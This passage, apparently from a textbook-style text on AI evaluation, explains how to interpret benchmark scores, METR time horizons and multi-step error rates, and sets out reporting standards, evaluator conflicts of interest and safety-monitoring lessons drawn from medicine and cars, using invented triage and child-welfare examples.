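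Some disputes remain after a retest because people disagree about what the capability includes. Language models did well on puzzles such as working out how one string of letters changes into another and applying the same change to a new string. They did worse when researchers put the alphabet in an unfamiliar order. One team concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without a tool for running code. Counting is either part of the skill or a separate obstacle, depending on how the evaluator defined "reasoning by analogy".

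Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a machine's success because it used a different method from a person. A general method of adding counts as an ability to add even if no human uses it, while a stored list of sums doesn't, since it fails on any sum that isn't in the list. This seems right, and it means evaluators should check whether a method works on new cases before they worry about whether it looks human.

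### Reducing many scores to a few abilities

An evaluator who has tested many systems on many benchmarks can use *factor analysis* to look for a few underlying abilities that might explain most of the scores. The method uses the correlations between tests. Here is an invented example with four systems.

| System | Medical exam | Triage messages | Arithmetic | Logic puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
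| P (small model) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Q (medium) | 75 | 75 | 65 | 65 | 70 |
| R (medium) | 65 | 65 | 75 | 75 | 70 |
| S (large) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The two medical tests have a correlation of 1, as do arithmetic and logic. The correlation between a medical test and either of the others is 0.6. Two factors reproduce the whole table. The *general factor* is how far a system's average score is above or below 70, which is −10 for P, 0 for Q and R, and +10 for S. The second is how much better a system is at medicine than at arithmetic and logic. It adds 5 points to Q's medical scores and takes 5 off its other two, and does the opposite for R.

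The general factor accounts for 80% of the variation in the scores. On each test, the average squared distance from 70 is 62.5, of which 50 comes from the general factor. But the general factor would not help a hospital choose between Q and R, which have the same average score but differ by 10 points on triage.

In this example, the general factor also increases with model size, so someone might call it "intelligence" when it only reflects which company trained the largest network. Kearns studied this problem in results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Social scientists have mostly applied the factor analysis they use for people, which leaves out model size. Computer scientists have used *scaling laws*, formulas that predict performance from size, but their version ignores measurement error in the scores.

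Kearns combined the two in what the thesis calls the structured capabilities model. Size affects a model's capabilities, and the capabilities affect its scores, with some random error:

capability = effect of size + whatever size doesn't explain

score = test average + weight × capability + error

In the invented table, removing the effect of size would eliminate the general factor and leave Q's strength in medicine and R's in mathematics. In the real results, the combined model removed a dominant factor that had mostly reflected size. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, after adjusting for the complexity of each statistical model. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting better than the scaling-law method.

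Predicting left-out tests is a demanding check, because a factor that only summarized the quirks of the original benchmarks would fail it. But the results come from one leaderboard, and the method requires each model's size, which the leading AI companies often keep secret. Removing the effect of size helps separate what models are good at from how large they are, but it doesn't mean that large models are no better.

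A general factor can still be useful. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. If a new model scores much higher on this kind of scale, it will probably also do better on another test of the same kind, so a company could use the scale to decide which five models to try in its product. The company can't use it to predict how many emergencies the product will miss. The scale also doesn't show that a model has one "general ability". Test scores could also be correlated because companies with more money improve their models at everything at once, even if training a model on more medical text didn't improve its arithmetic.

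A profile of several abilities keeps more of the information. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for each system and compares ways of combining them. At one extreme, a strength can make up for a weakness, and at the other, a system is only as good as its weakest relevant ability. Suppose the triage assistant rates 0.9 for medical knowledge and 0.3 for keeping track of a conversation. Its average is 0.6, but its knowledge won't help if it forgets that the patient mentioned blood thinners, so 0.3 is closer to how well it would perform.

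### Rankings and absolute scores

Benchmarks have influenced AI research even when nobody could say exactly what they measured. Quanta Magazine describes a 1987 DARPA speech recognition test in which the most advanced AI did no better than simple statistical methods. The result helped bring on a long period of low funding. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network easily beat other programs on ImageNet, and interest in the technology returned.

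Moritz Hardt's explanation that rankings carry over to new datasets while accuracy figures do not fits this history. Researchers in 2012 needed to know which method was better, and they could learn that from ImageNet results without knowing how often the network would be right about photographs taken on a phone.

| System | Clean test messages | Real users' messages |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 78% |
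| B | 90% | 70% |
| C | 85% | 61% |

In this invented case, the systems rank in the same order on the clean messages and with real users, so the company would be right to choose A. But if the health service requires 85%, all three pass on the clean messages and fail with real users. Most claims about capability are that a system is good enough, which a ranking can't show.

### METR's time horizon

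A benchmark score of 80% is hard to interpret, and models soon reach the top of any one benchmark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed a measure in a more familiar unit, human working time. An AI system's *50% time horizon* is how long humans take to do the tasks that the system completes in 50% of attempts.

METR collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a certain type of file from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. A medium one, writing a program that converts data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes. One of the longest, making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

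METR then paid skilled professionals to do the tasks. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and the length of a task is an average (the geometric mean) of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks, researchers had to estimate the length. AI agents attempted each task about eight times, and the team fitted a curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β]

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent has a 50% chance of success. The curve is much like the one in item response theory, except that a task's difficulty comes from human working time instead of the systems' own results.

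Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For a system with a two-hour 50% horizon, a ratio of five between the two lengths makes β about 0.86, and the curve then gives these figures.

| Time a person needs | Predicted chance that the system succeeds |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 99% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
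| 2 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

The 99% row is only an illustration, because METR doesn't think its tasks can measure reliability that high. But someone who needs a dependable assistant shouldn't take "two hours" as the length of work they can hand over without checking.

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. Kwa and colleagues trust this trend more than the figure for any one model. If the tasks of a given length are easy for AI, every model's measured horizon is too long, but the rate of growth hardly changes. Hardt's point about rankings applies here too, because errors that affect all systems alike cancel out in a comparison.

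### Where the time horizon stands, and what it leaves out

By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because there were few long tasks and the model could do most of them. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had revised its tasks in January, and METR (2026) acknowledges that this slightly changed what it was estimating, since a horizon always depends on the choice of tasks.

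METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models on millions of coding problems because a program can check whether the code runs, but they have no automatic way to check whether an evaluation is worth running.

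The time horizon is a less even unit than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth between 2 and 30 minutes may have been less impressive than it appears on the plot.

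METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, although people often take it to be how long an AI system can work by itself. It adds that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system has a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task.

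The people METR timed were also new to each project. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A problem that takes a contractor ten hours might therefore take a maintainer between 33 minutes and two hours. A ten-hour horizon may thus correspond to short jobs for a firm with experienced staff.

The horizon also covers only certain kinds of work. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so a 12-hour horizon in software is no evidence that a model can do 12 hours of nursing. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

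### From tasks to jobs

Epoch AI's index ranks Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the two most capable models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Such gaps arise partly because a system is more likely to make a mistake somewhere when a job has many steps. Suppose a job has ten steps, a system gets each one right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, the system finishes the job correctly about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

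If an AI system gets 95% of steps right on average and its mistakes are independent, it finishes about 60% of ten-step jobs correctly. Mistakes are rarely independent, though. If the system fails every step in 5% of jobs and makes no mistakes in the rest, it finishes 95% of jobs correctly. If no job has more than one mistake, it finishes only 50% correctly. The average success rate per step is the same in all three cases, so a company has to test whole jobs to find out which case applies.

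Checking the work also makes a large difference, for example when a checker catches four in five mistakes, raises no false alarms, and has the system redo the faulty work once, with the same chance of success as before.

| How the company checks the work | Jobs finished correctly |
|---|---|
| No checks | 60% |
| One check at the end, then redo the whole job | 79% |
| A check after every step, then redo that step | 89% |

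With a check after every step, the chance of getting a step right rises from 95% to 98.8% (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95), and the chance of getting all ten steps right is 89% (0.988^10). The gain disappears if the system makes the same mistake on its second try, or if the checker misses the same things as the system.

Systems can also catch their own mistakes, and they have become better at it. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31, while the later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, so part of the problem had moved elsewhere. (Its failures also came from harder tasks.)

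The time people spend checking an AI system's work limits how much a faster system can speed up a whole job. Suppose each of the ten steps takes a person an hour. If the system does them almost instantly but a person needs 30 minutes to check each one, the job still takes five hours. Doubling the system's speed would save almost no more time, but cutting each check to ten minutes would save over three hours.

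Speeding up one stage of a job can also move the bottleneck to a later stage. Suppose a laboratory produces ten ideas a month and can test four. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the laboratory still tests four, and its backlog grows by 16 a month instead of 6. The laboratory may still benefit if it can pick the best four of the 20, but we shouldn't expect its discoveries to double.

The triage company could run into the same problem. If its assistant answers instantly and twice as many people ask for advice, a clinic with the same number of appointments will have a longer queue. The company would have to measure how long patients wait to see a doctor, as well as whether the assistant refers the right patients.

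## Reporting an evaluation and judging one done by others

A hospital considering the triage assistant usually can't rerun the company's tests, so it has to rely on a written report. If the company leaves out how many replies it tested or who marked them, the hospital can't tell how much a score of 94% means.

### What a report has to contain

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reports on whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. They revised the list after feedback from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. An evaluator gets half a point for meeting the minimum for a criterion and a whole point for meeting the full standard.

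| Part of the evaluation | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | How many the model attempted, and one example with an answer | How the evaluators chose any subset, and whether the example is typical |
| Human graders | Their qualifications and instructions, whether they knew whose work they were marking, and whether they mostly agreed | How many there were, how the evaluators recruited them and settled disagreements, and a statistic for agreement |
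| Automated grader | Which model it was, its instructions, and whether anyone checked it against people or another grader | Any changes to the model, an example prompt and a figure for agreement |
| Settings | Model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools | Limits on time and text, and any difference in ability from the released version |
| Human baseline | How many people took part, their qualifications, scores, time and resources | How the evaluators recruited and motivated them, the uncertainty, and any differences from the AI's test |

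All of this has to be in one document, so a company that uses a public benchmark has to repeat the human scores in its own report, even if the benchmark's creators have already published them.

The STREAM criteria cover only the quality of the reporting, so a bad evaluation can get full marks. For example, evaluators who never checked their automated grader still get full credit if they briefly explain why. This is reasonable because a reader who knows about the gap can give the evaluation's results less weight, but it means that a high STREAM score is not evidence that a model is safe.

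McCaslin and colleagues expect the standard to extend easily to subjects such as cybersecurity, and most of it suits the triage assistant too, but the parts about weapons need replacing. The company should describe who will use the assistant and what could happen to them, instead of who might misuse the model. It should also test the product as users will get it and report the average score and the worst mistakes, whereas a test for dangerous abilities may require switching off the safeguards and reporting the model's best score.

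The criteria on interpretation apply here almost unchanged. Evaluators should state which results would have changed their conclusion, whether they told anyone this beforehand, and how long they had to consider the results before release. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a score below 60% on an easy test is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, while a higher score only justifies more testing. The triage company could interpret scores on its written cases the same way.

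A paragraph like this one would cover most of the essentials:

> From 4 to 8 May, the company tested version 3.2 of the assistant, which it plans to launch, on 600 of last year's 40,000 calls, drawing 200 at random from each of three groups. Two doctors who didn't know whose advice they were reading marked every reply. They agreed on 85% (Cohen's kappa 0.48), and a third doctor settled the rest. After weighting, the assistant was right on 94% of calls (margin of error 2.2 points) and 80% of ambulance calls (5.5 points). Twelve nurses drawn at random from the line's staff, who had six minutes per call and their usual manual, were right on 92% of calls (4 points). The company is delaying the launch because it had told the health service it would do so if the assistant scored below 85% on ambulance calls. The company paid for the test and employs everyone who ran it.

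### Clinical standards and government guidance

STREAM covers benchmarks and states that it isn't sufficient for studies of people using AI. Medicine has had a checklist for reporting randomized trials, CONSORT, since 1996. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension, adds items such as the AI system's version, the skill its users need, how researchers handled poor-quality input, how the output affected decisions, and an analysis of the system's errors. CHART, a separate checklist from 2025, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. The triage company should therefore use CHART for its tests on written cases and CONSORT-AI for a trial.

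Government guidance is newer and mostly voluntary. NIST released its draft on automated benchmarks in January 2026. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft advises evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and not to make claims beyond what the benchmark covers. In November NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for comments until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI, and uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they already had.

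The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record each change they make to their prompts or marking rules between runs, along with the reason for it and its effect. Without that record, a reader can't tell how many attempts came before the reported score.

Evaluators also have good reasons to keep some details private, such as patients' records or questions that could end up in training data. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), suggests publishing how evaluators built and checked a private dataset, and sharing more with trusted bodies. McCaslin and colleagues propose that an independent body see the sensitive details and publish a statement about them.

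### How much published research leaves out

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined 284 research papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long passages of AI-written text. Of these papers, 15% didn't report how many samples people judged, 23% didn't report how many people did the judging, and only 46% reported how much the judges agreed.

Where authors did give the number of samples, it ranged from 10 to 23,040, with a median of 170. If half of the samples are good, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points with 10 samples and 7.5 points with 170. Readers who don't know the number of samples can't tell how reliable the result is.

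The typical paper included 7 of the 20 details that Mei and colleagues looked for, and no team calculated beforehand how many samples it needed. Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information at all, so actual reporting is probably worse. Their own paper has a small inconsistency, because it reports that their coders agreed on 81% of yes-or-no questions, but a sample paragraph offered as a template gives 73%. Readers can spot this only because the paper reports coder agreement.

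*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, with 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The researchers used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks, in which people label or judge text, from these papers. The model's output agreed with a carefully checked set of labels 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human coders agreed with each other.

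Authors described how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks, but mentioned training for only 18.7% and made their guidelines available for 34.1%. The recruitment figure looks much better than that of Mei and colleagues, who found that 65% of papers didn't name a recruitment platform. The figures probably differ because many authors write that they used "experts" or "students" without explaining where they found them.

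Authors also reported less when people judged a model's output than when they built a dataset. Readers who want to know how good a model is need the fuller reporting on the judgments, because the paper's main claim may depend on them.

In 2022 the conferences that published these papers introduced a checklist that covers annotation. Reporting had already been improving, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no large immediate gain afterwards. If anything, progress slowed, though they can't tell what would have happened without the checklist. One weakness is that authors fill in such checklists themselves, and Mei and colleagues note that reviewers rarely check the answers.

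### Who ran the test

ISED recommends that evaluators disclose any relationship with the company whose system they tested. People with the best access to a system often have the most to gain from a good result.

| Who runs the test | Usual access | Possible source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including unreleased versions | It sells the system |
| Company that sells test data | Its own test items and the public product | Developers are its customers |
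| Paid tester | Whatever the contract allows | It wants another contract |
| Academics | Usually the public product | Funding from AI companies, and the appeal of a striking result |
| Government | Sometimes unreleased versions and secret test items | Political aims and support for national industry |

A developer can change a test before running it. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory methods, into one with open-ended questions. OpenAI explained that this made the test harder and more realistic, and McCaslin and colleagues agree that such changes can be useful. But scores on the two versions aren't comparable, and readers depend on the developer to tell them about the change.

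Companies that sell data to AI developers now also build tests for governments. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that Scale AI released with the US government's AI testing centre to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. Meta, which makes its own models, bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. There is no sign that the investment affected DualChem, but an agency that uses it to compare Meta's models with a rival's should know about the stake.

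OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath caused a dispute. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced o3's impressive score, because its contract with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open. The score may have been fair, but readers needed to know about the arrangement to judge that.

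Academics depend on AI companies too. Google and the Allen Institute for AI supported the work of Mei and colleagues with gifts. Those gifts hardly matter for a study of whether researchers report sample sizes, but they would matter a lot for one that ranked Google's models against others. Running the HELM tests cost $38,000, a figure Weidinger and colleagues cite, and would have cost more if Anthropic and Microsoft hadn't let the researchers use their models for free.

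Governments have the means to keep good tests secret. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a programme that grades models on data reserved for the purpose. But a government can also keep its methods secret. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House announced in August that it had finished a framework for testing advanced models, but did not publish the document or the measures it would use, so outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass.

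Despite the conflict of interest, a developer's full report on the current version can be better evidence than an independent test of an old version. But McCaslin and colleagues point out that companies in other industries have misled the public about safety. Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, which researchers at West Virginia University helped uncover by measuring emissions on the road. The hospital should therefore want someone other than the developer to design and run at least one test of the triage assistant.

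### Lessons from drug and car safety

Drug companies must test a new compound in the laboratory before giving it to patients. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing AI in similar stages, because faults found early are cheaper to fix and hurt fewer people. The triage company could start with written cases, then test the assistant with actors, and then with a few hundred real users while a nurse checks each recommendation before the user sees it. After that, it could offer the assistant to a random half of callers.

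Some harms are too rare to appear before release. Weidinger and colleagues describe how VAERS, a US database of reported vaccine side effects, helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines sometimes cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Officials then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for the group most at risk, males aged 12 to 17. Reports in another database showed that some medical devices failed more often for some racial groups, which led to new guidelines on whom to include in trials.

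The triage company needs a similar way for users, relatives and hospitals to report bad advice. These reports can reveal a new kind of failure, but not how common it is. If the company receives 30 reports of missed emergencies in a year and only one in ten missed emergencies is reported, there were actually 300. The number of reports may also rise only because a newspaper has written about the assistant.

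To measure the rate, the company has to follow up a random sample of users. Suppose it checks 100 emergencies a month and expects the assistant to have missed 5 of them. It could investigate whenever it finds 11 or more misses, which would happen by chance in about 1% of months. If an update doubled the miss rate to 10%, this rule would trigger an investigation within three months about 80% of the time. To get a faster warning, the company would have to check more cases or accept more false alarms.

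Somebody also has to collect the evidence year after year and be able to act on it. In the early 1900s, the US government chemist Harvey Wiley ran long experiments on the "Poison Squad", a group of volunteers who ate suspect food additives. Weidinger and colleagues argue that such work needed a central agency with money and staff. They also credit US car safety regulators with the recall of millions of defective vehicles and cite an estimate that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012. The regulators can't have been responsible for all of those, because their agency was created after a 1966 law. For AI, the international network includes institutes from ten members, but its best-practice guide is only advice.

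### Whether software changes too fast

A drug stays the same after approval, but the triage company may replace its model before a year-long trial ends. Delay can also do harm. Suppose a new version misses 5% of emergencies instead of 10%, on a line that gets 2,000 emergencies a year. If the company has to wait six months for approval, the old version will miss about 50 more emergencies than the new one would have. Mei and colleagues accept that teams working this fast may reasonably put speed ahead of thorough reporting, but they still want a basic record.

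This objection is convincing against a full trial of every version but weak against incident reporting, which becomes more useful the more often a product changes. Regulators can also approve changes in advance. Under guidance from 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical AI software submit a plan listing the changes they expect to make and the tests each must pass. The makers can then make those changes without a new application.

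A hospital could put similar terms in its contract. The company would rerun its saved test messages after any change. If it changed the model, it would also repeat the comparison with nurses and introduce the new version in stages. The company would go back to the old version if missed emergencies rose above an agreed limit.

### Appraising a headline

Suppose a company issues a press release with the headline "AI outperforms social workers at assessing families". The company tested its system on 300 closed case files from one county. The system judged from each file whether the child was in serious danger. Twenty social workers divided the same files among them, 15 each, and made the same judgment. The system was right in 243 cases (81%) and the social workers were right in 216 (72%).

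A reader could work through these questions in order.

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system and the social workers do? | A clearly described job that matches the headline | They "assessed families" |
| Which families were in the test? | A random sample of everyone referred to the agency | Cases that the company picked |
| What counted as a right answer? | Several kinds of evidence of harm, with an account of what they miss | Whether the agency took the child into care |
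| What did the system see? | An exact version saw only what was known at the time | "Our latest AI" read files that mention what happened later |
| Who were the social workers? | A random sample of staff, with their usual time and resources | Volunteers in a hurry |
| Which mistakes did each side make? | Missed children and false alarms, counted separately, with margins of error | A single accuracy figure |
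| Has anyone used it with real families? | A trial that followed what happened to the children | A survey of satisfied managers |
| Who ran and paid for the test? | An independent team that published its plan first and all its results afterwards | The seller, which published its best result |

The answer to the first question is enough to reject the headline. Assessing a family involves more than reading a file, and social workers had written these files after visiting homes and talking to the children. The system therefore depended on the work it supposedly does better.

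The company counted a child as in danger if the agency recorded serious harm within a year, so a child whose harm nobody noticed counted as safe. If the agency stepped in and protected a child, the company marked anyone who had correctly seen the danger as wrong. The social workers also had only ten minutes per file and couldn't phone a teacher or doctor, as they normally would.

The 81% looks much worse once the two kinds of mistake are separated.

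| | AI system | Social workers |
|---|---|---|
| Right about children later harmed, out of 30 | 12 | 21 |
| Right about other children, out of 270 | 231 | 195 |
| Right overall, out of 300 | 243 (81%) | 216 (72%) |

The system missed 18 of the 30 children who came to harm, twice as many as the social workers did. Suppose that 13 of the 30 were spotted by only one side, and that the social workers spotted 11 of those 13. If the two sides were equally good at spotting these children, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The social workers raised more false alarms, 75 compared with 39, and a needless investigation can be terrible for a family. But a program that called every child safe would raise no false alarms and be right about 270 of the 300 children, or 90%, which is more than either the system or the social workers got right.

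Nobody has tried the system with real families. The strongest claim the evidence allows is that, in the company's own test on 300 written case files from one county, the system matched later records of serious harm more often than 20 social workers did with ten minutes per file, but missed twice as many of the children who were harmed.
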